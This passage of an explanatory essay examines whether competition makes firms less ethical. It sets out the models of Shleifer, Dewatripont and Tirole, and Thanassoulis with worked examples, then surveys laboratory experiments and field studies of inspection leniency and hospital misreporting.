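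Universities do compete for professors and students, and Bok also blamed this competition, but it is harder to believe that their survival depends on it. Shleifer accepted that the wealthiest universities could afford to hold back because of their large endowments, although he thought they would only delay the trend. He also acknowledged that the extra money might help universities teach and do research. Many people see nothing wrong with a profitable football team.

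Ambition is a better rival explanation here than ordinary greed, because a nonprofit university has no owners to keep the money. A university with no competitors could still use another laboratory, and its president might sell online courses to pay for it.

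## Why fiercer competition can leave ethical choices unchanged

Thin profits make it harder for a business to cover the expense of acting ethically, but they also mean it gains less from each extra sale. A garage that earns $5 from a safety inspection has less reason to please a driver by ignoring worn brakes than one that earns $20. The irrelevance result depends on this second effect, which Shleifer did not consider. Dewatripont and Tirole proved that, under three conditions, this effect exactly cancels the extra temptation that competition creates, so a monopolist and a firm with a hundred rivals make the same ethical choice.

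### The model

Each firm chooses a price, p, and an ethical level, a. A higher a means better conduct, such as less pollution or less work done by children. The model has four other ingredients:

- W(a) is the effect of each unit sold on society, in dollars. It rises with a, but more and more slowly as the worst harms disappear.
- c(a) is the cost of making one unit. It rises with a when misconduct saves money.
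- φ(a) is what the firm's good conduct costs the customer, in dollars per unit. It rises with a for a driver who wants a lenient inspection and falls for a shopper who prefers shoes made by adults. For customers who don't know or don't care, it stays the same.
- α is the owner's ethical weight. An owner with an α of 0.25 would give up 25 cents of profit to prevent a dollar of harm.

Customers respond to the price plus whatever the firm's good conduct costs them, p + φ(a). Call this the net price, P, and let D(P) be the number of units the firm sells. In a simple version of the model, the owner maximizes

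V = [p − c(a)]D(P) + αW(a)D(P)

The first term is profit, and the second is the owner's concern about the effects of the firm's own sales. Since p equals P − φ(a), this is the same as

V = [P − φ(a) − c(a) + αW(a)]D(P)

Now suppose the owner behaves slightly better and adjusts the price to keep P the same. Customers find the offer exactly as attractive as before, so the firm's sales don't change. The best ethical level is therefore the one that makes αW(a) − c(a) − φ(a) as large as possible, which happens where

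αW′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a)

The prime marks stand for the change caused by a small increase in a. The left side is how much the owner values slightly better conduct on each unit. The right side is what that improvement costs per unit, including higher production costs and any discount needed to keep customers.

Demand cancels out because D(P) multiplied every term. A firm that sells twice as much pays twice as much for good conduct and does twice as much good. In Dewatripont and Tirole's main version, owners also care about the harm that rivals cause, but the condition is the same because rivals' sales don't change either when P stays the same.

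Suppose a dye works can clean its waste water in four steps, each costing 12 cents a shirt. The first step prevents 80 cents of harm per shirt, the second 60 cents, the third 40 cents and the fourth 20 cents. An owner with an α of 0.25 values the steps at 20, 15, 10 and 5 cents, so takes the first two. This is the owner's best choice whether the firm sells 1,000 shirts or 100,000, and whether it earns $5 or 50 cents on each. An owner with an α of 0.5 would take three steps.

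### Restless customers and thin markups

The result is more surprising when customers gain from misconduct, because an ethical firm then seems bound to lose them to its rivals. Suppose every driver in a city needs an annual inspection and would pay $2 more for a lenient one. A garage inspects 1,000 cars a year, earns a markup of $20 on each, and would lose 50 customers if it raised its price by $1. Drivers dislike a strict inspection as much as a $2 price increase, so being strict would lose the garage 100 customers and $2,000 a year.

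Then a price-comparison website makes drivers more willing to switch, so a $1 price increase would lose 200 customers instead of 50. Being strict now loses 400 customers, which is why people expect competition to make garages more lenient.

But a garage whose customers leave so easily can't keep a $20 markup. It will cut its price until a further cut would no longer raise its profit, which happens here at a markup of $5. (Raising the price by $1 would then bring in $1,000 from existing customers but lose 200 customers worth $5 each, which is also $1,000.) At that markup, losing 400 customers costs the garage $2,000, the same as before.

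Strictness costs the garage $2 a car with or without the website. The garage could also keep all its customers by being strict and charging $2 less, at the same cost. An owner who values a strict inspection at more than $2 will insist on one either way.

Dewatripont and Tirole showed that the result also holds when firms compete by choosing how much to produce, and when they quietly cooperate to keep prices high. They concluded that governments worried about ethics should focus less on how many rivals a firm has and more on who manages it and how it pays those managers. A manager who receives a tenth of the profit but cares about harm as much as an owner does behaves like an owner with ten times the α, so raising the manager's share makes misconduct more tempting.

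Workers and investors can also help cover the cost of ethical choices by accepting less money. Suppose a shoemaker would give up 60 cents a pair to avoid child labor, the workers would accept 30 cents less per pair to work in a shop without it, and the lenders would accept 20 cents less. Together they would give up $1.10 a pair, enough to cover an extra cost of $1.

### The shoemaker with a fixed ethical weight

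Suppose an owner in the shoe district values avoiding child labor at a fixed $1.20 a pair. Refusing to use it costs her only $1 a pair, so she refuses when shoes sell for $11. She still refuses at $9.50, where the typical owner in the earlier example gave in, and even at $9, where she earns nothing. The number of rivals doesn't change her choice either. If new shops took half of her 1,000 monthly sales, the cost of refusing would fall from $1,000 to $500 and the value she places on it from $1,200 to $600, so she would still refuse.

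In this model, high profits don't make owners more ethical. An owner who values avoiding child labor at only 80 cents a pair would hire children even if shoes sold for $20.

Shleifer's assumption changes the result. Suppose that our shoemaker would give up $1.20 when the price is $11 and she earns $2,000 a month, and that this amount falls in proportion to her income. It drops below $1 once she earns less than about $1,670 a month, so she starts hiring children when the price falls below about $10.67.

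The equations show exactly where the two theories part. Dewatripont and Tirole's owner values every dollar equally. Let U(π) instead be the satisfaction an owner gets from a profit of π, and let β be the weight she puts on social harm. The condition for the best ethical level becomes

[β/U′(π)]W′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a)

Demand still cancels out, but profit remains in the owner's effective ethical weight, β/U′(π), where U′(π) is the value to her of one more dollar. If she values an extra dollar more when profits are low, this weight falls as competition reduces her profit. If she values it the same at every profit level, the weight is constant and the irrelevance result returns.

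A fixed weight is plausible for an investor who owns small stakes in hundreds of companies and would hardly notice a bad year at one of them. Shleifer's assumption seems to better fit a shoemaker whose family lives on what the shop earns. Both sides assume, rather than measure, how owners' scruples change with their profits.

### Concern and costs that do not grow with sales

The result also requires an owner's concern to grow in proportion to the quantity sold. Some people object mainly to doing something at all, and less to how much of it they do. Suppose a shoemaker would pay up to $1,200 a month to avoid employing children, no matter how many pairs she sells, and that refusing to employ them costs her $1 a pair. She refuses at 1,000 pairs a month, but hires them at 1,500, because refusing would then cost $1,500.

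Competition can make such an owner more or less likely to refuse. If new shops take some of her customers, refusing costs her less, so she is more likely to do it. If the government breaks up a price-fixing agreement and every shop sells more, refusing costs her more.

The cost of ethical conduct must also be proportional to output. A treatment plant that costs $60,000 a year adds 60 cents to the cost of a shirt at a factory making 100,000 shirts a year, but $1.20 at a factory making 50,000. An owner who values clean water at $1 a shirt would run the plant at the larger factory but not at the smaller one. Competition can therefore make conduct worse if it divides the market among smaller firms, even though every owner's α is the same. It has no such effect if the firms stay the same size.

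### When prices cannot fall

The third condition is that firms can change their prices. Suppose the government sets the inspection fee, which leaves every garage a markup of $20. After the website opens, being strict still loses a garage 400 customers, but each is now worth $20, so the garage loses $8,000. Only an owner who values strictness at more than $8 a car will stay strict, compared with $2 when garages could set their own prices.

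For a symmetric industry in which everyone buys, Dewatripont and Tirole write the condition as

[αW′(a) − c′(a)]/φ′(a) = ηL

Here η is the percentage of its customers a firm would lose by raising its price 1 percent, and L is the markup as a share of the price. When firms set their own prices, L falls as η rises, so their product is always 1. When the price is fixed, more competition raises η but doesn't change L. Firms then engage in more misconduct if their customers gain from it, but less if their customers dislike it, because good conduct is the only way left to attract those customers.

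A higher fixed fee has the same effect as more competition because it makes each customer more valuable. Taxi fares and doctors' fees are often fixed. *Incentives and Ethics* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2019), an earlier version of the theory, also includes the example of online services that can't cut their price because they are already free.

### When the replacement argument is right

The replacement argument can be correct when prices are fixed. Suppose a town has two garages and 1,000 drivers, each garage makes $20 per inspection, and all the drivers go to whichever garage is more lenient. If both garages are strict, each inspects 500 cars. A garage that became lenient would gain the other's 500 customers and make $10,000 more, but all 1,000 cars would then get a lenient inspection. That is $10 for each car, so if both owners value strictness at more than $10 a car, both will stay strict.

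If one garage is already lenient, however, the other would lose all its customers by being strict, without making any car safer. The same two owners could therefore end up both strict or both lenient, and once both are lenient, each can truthfully say that being strict alone would be pointless.

The argument is much weaker if garages can set their own prices. A strict garage could then win drivers back with a discount of slightly more than $2, and each car it inspected would be one fewer inspected by the lenient garage.

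Dewatripont and Tirole report that earlier work by Martin Dufwenberg and colleagues and by Joel Sobel identified conditions under which people who care about others behave in competitive markets just as selfish people would. In those earlier models, people can help or harm others only by changing prices or the quantities that others trade, and a single trader in a huge market can do neither. But in Dewatripont and Tirole's model, owners can change the harm done by each unit they sell, however small their firm is.

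This answer doesn't cover every use of the replacement argument. When the only ethical choice is not to sell, it still matters whether somebody else will sell instead. An arms dealer who refuses to supply a dictator, for example, can't keep the customer by offering a discount.

### When an ethical firm cannot cover its costs

A firm may be legally free to cut its price but unable to afford to. At $8.75 a pair, the shoemaker who refuses to hire children loses $250 a month. If she cares about harm no matter who causes it, she would rather take that loss than leave 1,000 pairs a month to rivals who employ children, because avoiding that is worth $1,200 to her. But she can't keep taking the loss for long unless someone else covers it.

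If nobody does, her next decision depends on which harm she cares about. An owner who cares only about the harm in her own shop will close it, because the $750 she could earn with child labor is less than $1,200. An owner who cares about the total harm in the district may hire children, because closing would cost her $750 a month and spare no child if her rivals made the same shoes instead.

The break-even constraint is most harmful when buyers gain from misconduct. Suppose competition reduces a garage's markup to 50 cents. An owner who wants to be strict and keep every customer would have to cut the price by $2 and lose $1.50 on each car. The only way to keep them all without losing money is to be more lenient.

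A nonprofit garage that charges exactly what an inspection costs is in this position from the start. If its only rivals are other nonprofits, they can all choose the level of strictness that is best for society. Dewatripont and Tirole showed that a single for-profit garage entering the market can undo this when competition is intense. Drivers would leave a nonprofit that stayed much stricter than the newcomer, and it would then have no influence over how their cars were inspected. A nonprofit that cares about road safety therefore loosens its standards to keep its customers.

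As competition grows without limit, every firm's conduct converges on what the least ethical for-profit firm would choose. Dewatripont and Tirole call this a race to the "supplier ethical bottom." Even that firm may still act ethically to some degree, because the concerns of workers and investors affect its choices. For example, mechanics who accept lower wages to work in a strict garage reduce the cost of strictness for any owner, including a greedy one. Dewatripont and Tirole suggest protecting nonprofits from for-profit rivals in such markets instead of weakening competition everywhere.

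Under milder competition, ethical firms can do well because they have an extra reason to cut prices. Each customer they win is one that a less ethical firm loses. Dewatripont and Tirole found that an ethical firm can attract more customers than any of its less ethical rivals when most of its rivals are less ethical and it can still cover its costs. But if prices are fixed, the less ethical firms always sell more.

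Critics think the exceptions matter more than the general result. *The Morality of Markets. A Critique* (2025) argues that competition favors the replacement of highly ethical suppliers by less ethical ones, and that markets produce too little ethical conduct even when highly ethical suppliers are present, because markets transmit moral values imperfectly. The critique partly builds on a danger that Dewatripont and Tirole had already accepted. How often firms operate so close to their break-even point is a factual question that can't be settled by the theorem.

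### What customers know about each firm

Dewatripont and Tirole's basic model assumes that customers can see how each firm behaves, but the result can hold even when they can't. Suppose shoppers would pay 80 cents more for shoes made by adults, and there is a one-in-four chance that a scandal will reveal who made a particular firm's shoes. Each owner can then expect good conduct to bring in only 20 cents more a pair on average. That makes misconduct more likely, but adding rivals makes no further difference if the chance of a scandal stays the same.

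*Do market forces erode moral actions?*, by Baland and Ferroni, considers customers who have only a general impression of how ethical an industry is. The number and size of firms then matter. Suppose shoppers would pay 80 cents more a pair if no shop in the district employed children, and proportionately less if some did. If one shop stopped employing children, the price would rise by 8 cents in a district of ten shops, but by less than a cent in a district of a hundred. For an owner who valued avoiding child labor at 95 cents a pair, the total benefit of refusing would be $1.03 in the smaller district and less than 96 cents in the larger one. If child labor saved an amount between those totals, the owner would refuse to hire children in the smaller district and hire them in the larger one.

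This is a serious objection for goods such as shoes, since few shoppers know which workshop made a pair. It matters less for garages and doctors, because customers usually learn how lenient each one is.

### Thanassoulis's answer: it depends on the market and the dilemma

*Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis, 2023) studies misconduct that customers can't see when they buy, such as a financial adviser selling unsuitable insurance. Firms set their prices, and customers choose a firm. Each firm then secretly decides how much to gain from misconduct. A regulator may catch the firm and confiscate some or all of its profit.

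Suppose a firm's markup is m and it gains y dollars from misconduct on each sale. Let k be the expected share of its profit that it loses to penalties for each dollar of y, and let e be the moral discomfort the owner feels for each dollar gained. The owner's payoff per sale is

(m + y)(1 − ky) − ey

and the best choice for the owner, unless it is negative, is

y = (1 − e − km)/(2k)

As in Dewatripont and Tirole's model, the firm's choice does not depend on its number of sales. It does depend on the markup, because a higher markup leaves more profit for the regulator to confiscate. Suppose k is 0.05 and the owner feels discomfort equivalent to losing 40 cents for each dollar gained through misconduct. At a markup of $12, the firm behaves honestly. At $10 it takes $1 from each customer through misconduct, and at $4 it takes $4.

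If competition lowers markups, it therefore increases misconduct, as Shleifer expected. The owner has less to lose by being caught, while the strength of the owner's conscience, e, stays the same. Thanassoulis called the claim that wealthier people are more ethical "debatable," and his model doesn't depend on it. A fixed fine for each wronged customer would remove the effect, because it would hurt firms with thin markups just as much as firms with larger ones.

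Customers can end up worse off despite the lower prices. When the markup in the example falls from $10 to $4, customers save $6, but the firm takes another $3 from them through misconduct. If each dollar taken does $3 of harm, they lose $9, which is more than they save. They may still benefit from having more firms to choose from. If at least two thirds of customers saw the danger, their distrust of low prices would keep firms honest.

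However, competition does not always lower markups. Thanassoulis distinguishes mass markets, where firms respond to new rivals by cutting prices, from niche markets, where they give up on wavering customers and charge loyal ones more. Credit cards are one of his examples of a niche market, because interest rates have stayed high even though hundreds of banks issue cards. In a niche market, more rivals lead to higher markups, so firms have more to lose from a penalty and engage in less misconduct.

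He also distinguishes between two kinds of moral dilemma. The equations above describe an unemotional one, in which the owner weighs how much harm each sale does. An emotional dilemma provokes immediate revulsion, which Thanassoulis treats as a fixed cost of doing anything wrong. Suppose an adviser would not launder money for less than $10,000 a year. If laundering earned her $3 per client, she might do it with 5,000 clients but not with 1,000. Having many small rivals would leave her with fewer clients and so keep her honest, much as it did the shoemaker who would pay a fixed sum not to employ children.

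| Market | Kind of dilemma | Few firms | Many firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | Unemotional | Honest | Misconduct |
| Niche | Unemotional | Misconduct | Honest |
| Mass | Emotional | Honest | Honest |
| Niche | Emotional | Misconduct | Honest |

These results assume that customers are not too suspicious. With an intermediate number of firms, an emotional dilemma can lead to either outcome.

Only the first row of the table supports Shleifer's prediction, but that row describes a common situation in which many firms sell similar products and misconduct seems like a minor compromise. Good conduct can also spread in such markets. Thanassoulis showed that if one of two competing owners becomes more ethical and raises her price, her rival can raise his price as well. The larger markup gives him more to lose from a penalty, so he behaves better.

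The weakest part of the theory is how it sorts dilemmas into emotional and unemotional ones. Thanassoulis draws on brain-imaging studies of people considering moral puzzles, but he acknowledges that he is conjecturing that money laundering is emotional and selling unsuitable products is not. He also argues that professional bodies teach their members to treat ethics as a set of rules, which could turn an unemotional dilemma into an emotional one. This training should help most in mass markets with many small firms, such as financial advice, but it could introduce misconduct where only a few firms compete.

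Thanassoulis expects emotional reactions to be strongest when the harm is direct and physical. A shoemaker who sees children working in his own shop may therefore face a different dilemma from an importer who buys the same shoes from a subcontractor abroad. If so, competition among many small firms could keep children out of the shoemaker's shop while making the importer less careful about who made the shoes.

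## Laboratory experiments on competition and moral choice

The models of Shleifer, Dewatripont and Tirole, and Thanassoulis take an owner's moral preferences as given and predict how the owner will respond to competition. Experiments can test whether competing makes people care less about harm, a possibility the models leave out. Shleifer's theory doesn't require this effect, but if it happens, competition is more damaging than he supposed.

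### Money or a mouse's life

The best-known experiment appeared in the journal Science in 2013. The economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech showed 124 people in Bonn a video of how mice die, then offered each of them €10 to agree to the gassing of a healthy young mouse. Forty-six percent took the money. Participants learned only afterwards that the mice were surplus animals that a laboratory would otherwise have killed. The experimenters kept alive every mouse that a participant saved.

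Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral* reported that another 72 people took part in a market with one buyer and one seller. Each pair bargained in ten rounds over how to divide €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. This time, 72 percent of the sellers were willing to accept €10 or less at least once. The Local's *Mice games reveal why we sell out our morals* (2013) reported that in a market with seven buyers and nine sellers, 76 percent were willing to trade and the average price of a mouse's life was only €5.10.

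These results are better evidence about the effect of markets than about the effect of competition. Most of the increase, from 46 to 72 percent, occurred when a single seller faced a single buyer, with no rivals on either side. Adding rivals raised the share by only about four percentage points. It also lowered the price, but the price of any good would probably fall if nine sellers competed for seven buyers. *Where to Look for the Morals in Markets?* compared markets that harmed outsiders with markets that didn't, and found that moral behavior showed up in a lower volume of trade. A fall in price alone is therefore poor evidence that sellers have lost their scruples.

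### One decision or ten

In the mouse experiment, people who decided alone did so only once, while the pairs in the market bargained ten times. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) tested whether this repetition, rather than the market, had caused the difference between the two groups.

The experimenters offered pairs of students in Zurich 20 Swiss francs to divide. If a pair did not take the money, the experimenters donated 60 francs to a charity, enough for an operation on a leprosy patient in India. In the market version, the two students bargained. In the other version, one student decided alone which divisions to accept. Some students did this once and others ten times, with one of the ten rounds chosen at random to count. The table shows how many of the 404 students who made decisions were willing to cancel the donation for 10 francs or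 less.

| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Comparing one decision made alone with ten rounds in a market reproduces the mouse experiment's result almost exactly. But when both settings have the same number of rounds, the market makes no difference with one round and a difference small enough to be due to chance with ten.

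Part of the effect of repetition comes from how both studies counted. A student who accepted 10 francs or less in any round counted as willing, so ten rounds gave a wavering student ten chances to give in. Someone with a one-in-ten chance of giving in each round has about a 65 percent chance of doing so at least once. But when Bartling and colleagues used each student's median answer instead, the share of willing students was still about 57 percent in both ten-round versions. They suggest that some students treated a generous choice in one round as permission for a selfish one in another.

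Repetition may also matter outside the laboratory, since a shoemaker repeatedly decides whom to hire. But a monopolist makes the same decision just as often, so repetition is no reason to expect worse conduct where firms have more rivals.

### Clean products and cheaper harmful ones

Traders in the mouse and leprosy experiments could not do business without causing harm. In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015) studied a market where they could. Sellers chose between a product that harmed a third party and a harmless one that cost more to make, and customers chose which to buy. In Switzerland, many sellers and customers persistently avoided the harmful product, and the harmless one sold at a higher price. Increasing competition among sellers did not reduce this concern for outsiders.

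Concern was still somewhat weaker in the market than outside it. *Morals in multi-unit markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2020), in a later summary, reports that Swiss participants made the fair choice about 14 percentage points more often when they decided individually than in the market, although the difference was not statistically significant in every analysis. The gap was slightly larger in China.

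This experiment comes much closer to Shleifer's shoemakers, because misconduct lowered a seller's costs and rivals could undercut a seller who refused. But the sellers had limited capacity, so one with a cheap, harmful product couldn't take over the whole market. Bartling, Valero and Weber removed this limit in *Is Social Responsibility a Normal Good?* Each market had six firms, six customers and six bystanders, and any firm could supply all six customers. The most harmful product cost 20 points to make and took 60 points from the bystanders. Every extra point spent on production prevented 6 points of harm, so a harmless product cost 30. In the first ten rounds, participants still prevented about a third of the possible harm, so some concern for outsiders survived.

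The same experiment, which had 756 participants, tested Shleifer's assumption that ethical conduct is a normal good. After ten rounds, the experimenters raised some customers' income from 100 points a round to 200 or 400. Doubling everyone's income had almost no effect. Quadrupling it increased the share of harm prevented by about 37 percentage points more than in markets where incomes stayed the same. Firms also raised their markups on the cleaner products, so some of what customers paid to protect bystanders went to the firms instead.

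This supports the optimistic half of Shleifer's argument, at least for very large increases in income. It does not test the pessimistic half, in which owners give up less for ethics as their own incomes fall, because the experimenters changed only customers' incomes and never reduced them. Bartling and colleagues also describe a smaller experiment by Friedrichsen in which richer customers chose the responsible product 10 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for poorer ones. That experiment had only 37 customers, so it is weak evidence against their finding.

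### When someone else would do it anyway

Falk instead attributed the behavior in large markets to the fact that traders could tell themselves, "If I don't buy or sell, someone else will." The University of Bonn's *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013) quotes him calling this logic a general characteristic of markets. He and two colleagues later tested this reasoning, the replacement argument, without a market.

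Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, put 128 people into groups of eight and assigned eight mice to each group. Everyone chose privately between €10 and nothing, and if anyone in a group took the money, all eight of its mice died. Fifty-nine percent took it, including at least one person in every group, so all the groups' mice died. Among people who decided alone about one mouse, 46 percent took the money.

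The comparison group of 124 people appears to be the one from the 2013 experiment, so the two results are not entirely independent. But the effect was larger in a second experiment with 481 new participants, who could keep €10 or give €15 to a charity for children with cancer. Forty percent of people deciding alone kept the money, compared with 58 percent of people in groups of eight, where one selfish choice canceled all eight donations. After the groups learned the outcome and chose again, their share rose to 71 percent, while people deciding alone behaved much as before.

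In another version, the eight people chose one after another and could see the earlier choices. Once somebody had canceled the donations, about 95 percent of those who chose later took the money.

People who decided at the same time greatly overestimated their influence. When 58 percent of people are selfish, the chance that all seven others in a group are generous is about 0.2 percent. Participants who believed their choice mattered more were less likely to take the money, so more accurate beliefs would probably have made them behave worse. In both experiments, about 18 percent of those who were certain their choice made no difference still refused the money.

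The rule in these experiments was extreme, because refusing had no effect unless everyone else refused too. In a real market, the effect of refusing depends on whether rivals can take over the lost sales, which Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman varied in their experiment. In their markets, five buyers and five sellers traded for profit, and every trade canceled a €1.50 donation for measles vaccines. The first trades gave a buyer and seller as much as €3.80 to share, but the last ones gave them only 20 cents.

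When each trader could trade only once, 16 percent tried to make trades that brought a tiny profit. The share rose to 32 percent when each could trade three times, and to 83 percent when any trader could make all fifteen of the market's possible trades, so that refusing a trade would only hand it to somebody else. The market had ten traders in every version, so conduct worsened as existing rivals became able to trade more, without any increase in their number.

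Ziegler and colleagues also asked participants how appropriate it was to trade. The answers were about the same in all three markets, so the people who traded most freely did not consider trading more appropriate than the others did. This fits Shleifer's account, in which owners do what they condemn. The experimenters then formed some groups only from people with moderate scruples, and these groups behaved just as badly. In the earlier shoe district example, ten owners who didn't mind child labor had to go first, but these traders only needed to expect that somebody would.

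The experiment also reopened the question of whether markets matter apart from repetition. Even in the one-trade market, people cared less about the donation than people who decided alone the same number of times, which contradicts the leprosy experiment. One possible reason is that a student in Zurich who refused the money often also cost a partner money, even when deciding alone, whereas a person deciding alone in Amsterdam gave up only his or her own money.

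Expectations about other people can also improve conduct. In *Public Discourse and Socially Responsible Market Behavior*, Bartling, Valero and colleagues (2024) found in three experiments that discussion among market participants generally made trade more responsible. It also strengthened their belief that others supported responsible trade. The effect was much weaker when people could opt out of the discussion.

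### Forty-five experiments on the same question

Disagreements like these are hard to settle because experiments use different tasks, payments and harms. In *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues therefore asked other researchers to design online experiments on whether competition affects moral behavior. Every design had to compare a group that competed with one that didn't, pay participants real money and avoid deceiving them. Ninety-five teams submitted designs. The organizers chose 50 at random, and 45 of these went ahead. In January 2022, 18,123 people completed the experiments, about 400 for each design.

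Published studies can give a misleading answer to a question like this, because journals may prefer striking results and researchers may report whichever analysis produces them. The project guarded against both problems. Each team registered its measure of moral behavior and its planned analysis before anyone collected data. The organizers then recruited the participants, assigned them to the designs at random, analyzed the data themselves and included all 45 results in the average. They also registered the computer code that picked the designs.

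The designs had little in common beyond the question:

- In one, people solved puzzles for five minutes and earned 10 pence for every correct answer they reported, so they could cheat by exaggerating. Those who competed received another 70 pence if they reported more than a randomly chosen rival.
- In another, people first did a tedious task on a computer, with a £10 prize for the best of 25 in the competitive version. They then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity.
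- A third awarded only symbolic medals, after which people could pay a small amount to increase or reduce the earnings of others in their group.

On average, competition made behavior slightly worse. The effect was −0.086 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.144 to −0.027. A standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another, and by the usual convention even an effect of 0.2 is small. If people who don't compete exaggerate their scores by two puzzles on average, with a standard deviation of four, an effect of this size would raise the average exaggeration to about 2.3 puzzles.

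The true average may be smaller still. In four designs, people seemed to drop out of the competitive and noncompetitive versions at different rates, which can bias the comparison. Allowing for this reduced the effect to −0.066. The teams also rated one another's designs. There was some evidence of harm from competition only in the lower-rated half, although ratings did not predict the size of the effect across all 45 designs.

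The effect of competition also varied widely between designs. Seven designs produced at least suggestive evidence that competition made behavior worse, two produced such evidence that it made behavior better, and 36 produced no clear evidence either way. Results from experiments with 400 people each would vary somewhat by chance, but Huber and colleagues attributed about 73 percent of the variation to differences between the designs. They estimated that the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.169, about twice the size of the average effect. If those effects follow a bell curve, the true effect of competition would be to improve behavior in roughly three of every ten such designs.

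This is a good reason to be cautious about every other experiment described here, including the one with the mice. Each used one design, or a few closely related ones, and another equally sensible design might have produced a different result.

The organizers classified the designs by the kind of moral behavior they measured, by whether winning paid money, and by whether misconduct affected a person's chance of winning. Together, these features explained only about 6 percent of the variation.

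Shleifer's theory covers only misconduct that gives a firm an advantage, so the most relevant difference among the designs is whether moral behavior affected the chance of winning. It did in 26 designs but not in the other 19. If this advantage drives people to misbehave, competition should have had a noticeably larger effect in those 26. The project found no clear sign of this, though 45 designs are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

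One of the teams found a result closer to Shleifer's income channel. Its members reported in The Conversation (2023) that the losers of their number-guessing contest became more dishonest, with an effect of −0.34, while the winners did not change. They suggested that being at a disadvantage, rather than competition itself, corrupts people. A shoemaker who has lost income to cheaper rivals resembles the losers. But the team had not set out to test this, the finding comes from a single design, and nobody had yet repeated it.

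### What a laboratory leaves out

Experiments are good at isolating a moral choice because the experimenter can change whether people compete while keeping the money and the harm the same, which almost never happens in an industry. Participants can also play firms that set prices. In *The interaction between competition and unethical behaviour* (Feltovich, 2025), they played either a monopolist or one of two competing firms, and some reported their own production costs based on a die roll, so they could lie.

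No experiment described here made a participant's living depend on the result. In the 45-design project, everyone received £1.30 for taking part, the average bonus could not exceed £1.70, and nobody could lose money. A session was supposed to last at most 15 minutes, and people competed against strangers online. Huber and colleagues warned that laboratory or field experiments might give different results. Larger stakes could make people more willing to cheat, but could also make the harm seem more serious.

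Experiments could test the income channel better than these have. An experimenter could let participants who play shop owners earn a comfortable income for many rounds, then lower the price they receive and see whether they give up less to protect a bystander. Even so, the participants would be losing a windfall from that afternoon rather than income their families had lived on for years.

The survival channel is much harder to reproduce in a laboratory because it works by removing people from the market. Participants in an experiment normally stay until the end, and no newcomer with lower costs replaces them. Suppose falling prices closed every shoe workshop that refused to hire children. Children would then make all the shoes, but an experimenter who tested each owner's scruples before and after would find that no owner's scruples had changed.

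## What happens to misconduct when real firms face more rivals

Field studies can follow businesses that can fail and whose owners depend on them for a living. But researchers rarely see misconduct directly, and they can't assign rivals to firms at random. A district with many garages may also have newer cars or richer drivers, which could also affect misconduct. The better studies use signs of misconduct in ordinary records, and differences in competition that the firms' own conduct did not cause.

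### Emissions tests in New York

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues found in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013) that garages in New York State passed more cars on emissions tests when they had more rivals nearby. The study covered 28 million tests at 11,423 licensed private stations between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the fee at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so strict stations couldn't compensate by charging less.

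A station that failed a car risked losing the owner's repair business as well as the testing fee. The owner of a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee might spend $2,200 a year on service and repairs, about half of it gross profit for the garage. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to come back the next year.

Bennett and colleagues counted the other stations within 0.2 miles (about two city blocks) of each station. They compared cars of the same make and model, allowing for age, mileage, year and area. Each additional station raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Since 93 percent of cars passed anyway, each additional station led to a pass for roughly one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed. The first nearby rival had about three times that effect, and leniency seemed to keep rising until about the sixth.

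Pass rates did not rise with the number of neighbors at the 442 stations that tested only their owners' fleets, such as police cars or a utility's vans, and had no customers to lose. Nor did they rise for luxury cars, whose owners are less inclined to try another garage. These findings count against the possibility that garages close together pass more cars because they differ in other ways or learn tricks from one another.

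The most telling comparison is between older and newer cars, because one way of cheating worked better on the older ones. A mechanic can erase the fault codes stored in a car's computer, but this also resets several self-checks that the car completes only after more driving. The rules allowed cars from model years 1996 to 2000 to take the test with two self-checks incomplete, and newer cars with only one. Each additional nearby rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. It is hard to think of an innocent explanation that fits all these results.

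New stations responded to nearby rivals about four times as strongly as established ones. They had good reason to fear failure, since 40 percent of them stopped testing within a year and another 34 percent stopped the year after. New stations with no rivals nearby were stricter than established ones, but Bennett and colleagues estimate that they became more lenient once they had about five. This seems to fit Shleifer's survival channel better than his income channel, although new owners may also be poorer than established ones.

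The effect is small compared with the cheating found in earlier studies of California, Mexico and New York, which estimated that stations fraudulently passed between 20 and 50 percent of the cars that should have failed. Those estimates come from older tailpipe tests, which are easier to manipulate, but they suggest that a good deal of leniency would remain even if no station had a rival nearby. A station with no rival within two blocks may still have a rival half a mile away, so the study can't show what a true monopolist would do.

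New York's fixed fee makes it one of the exceptions to the irrelevance result, so the findings don't contradict Dewatripont and Tirole. Their theory also implies that a higher fixed fee should make leniency more tempting, but near the border between the two fee zones, Bennett and colleagues found no clear difference in how stations responded to competition. That is unsurprising if a loyal customer is worth $1,100 a year in repairs, because the $16 difference in fees is small by comparison.

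Habte and Holm (2022), in *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient*, reached a similar conclusion from 22.5 million Swedish roadworthiness tests between 2010 and 2015. Sweden had designed its inspection market to weaken the incentive to break the rules. They used instrumental variables, a method that relies only on differences in competition that have an outside cause, so other features of busy districts are less likely to explain the result.

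Credit rating agencies also have customers who want leniency, because the companies that issue bonds pay for the ratings. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that ratings rose after a third agency entered the market. According to Bennett and colleagues, the inflated ratings were not explicitly illegal but gave investors less accurate information.

### Hospitals and nursing homes

Nonprofit hospitals also compete for patients. Jason Snyder, one of Bennett's coauthors, had earlier studied American liver-transplant centers, where sicker patients receive priority. Centers facing more competition exaggerated how ill their patients were by admitting them to intensive care unnecessarily. This was dishonest but within the centers' legal discretion. It did little harm to patients' health overall, because the exaggerations canceled out and the livers went where they would have gone if every center had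 been honest. The centers resemble the fruit importers who all bribed an official to move up the same queue.

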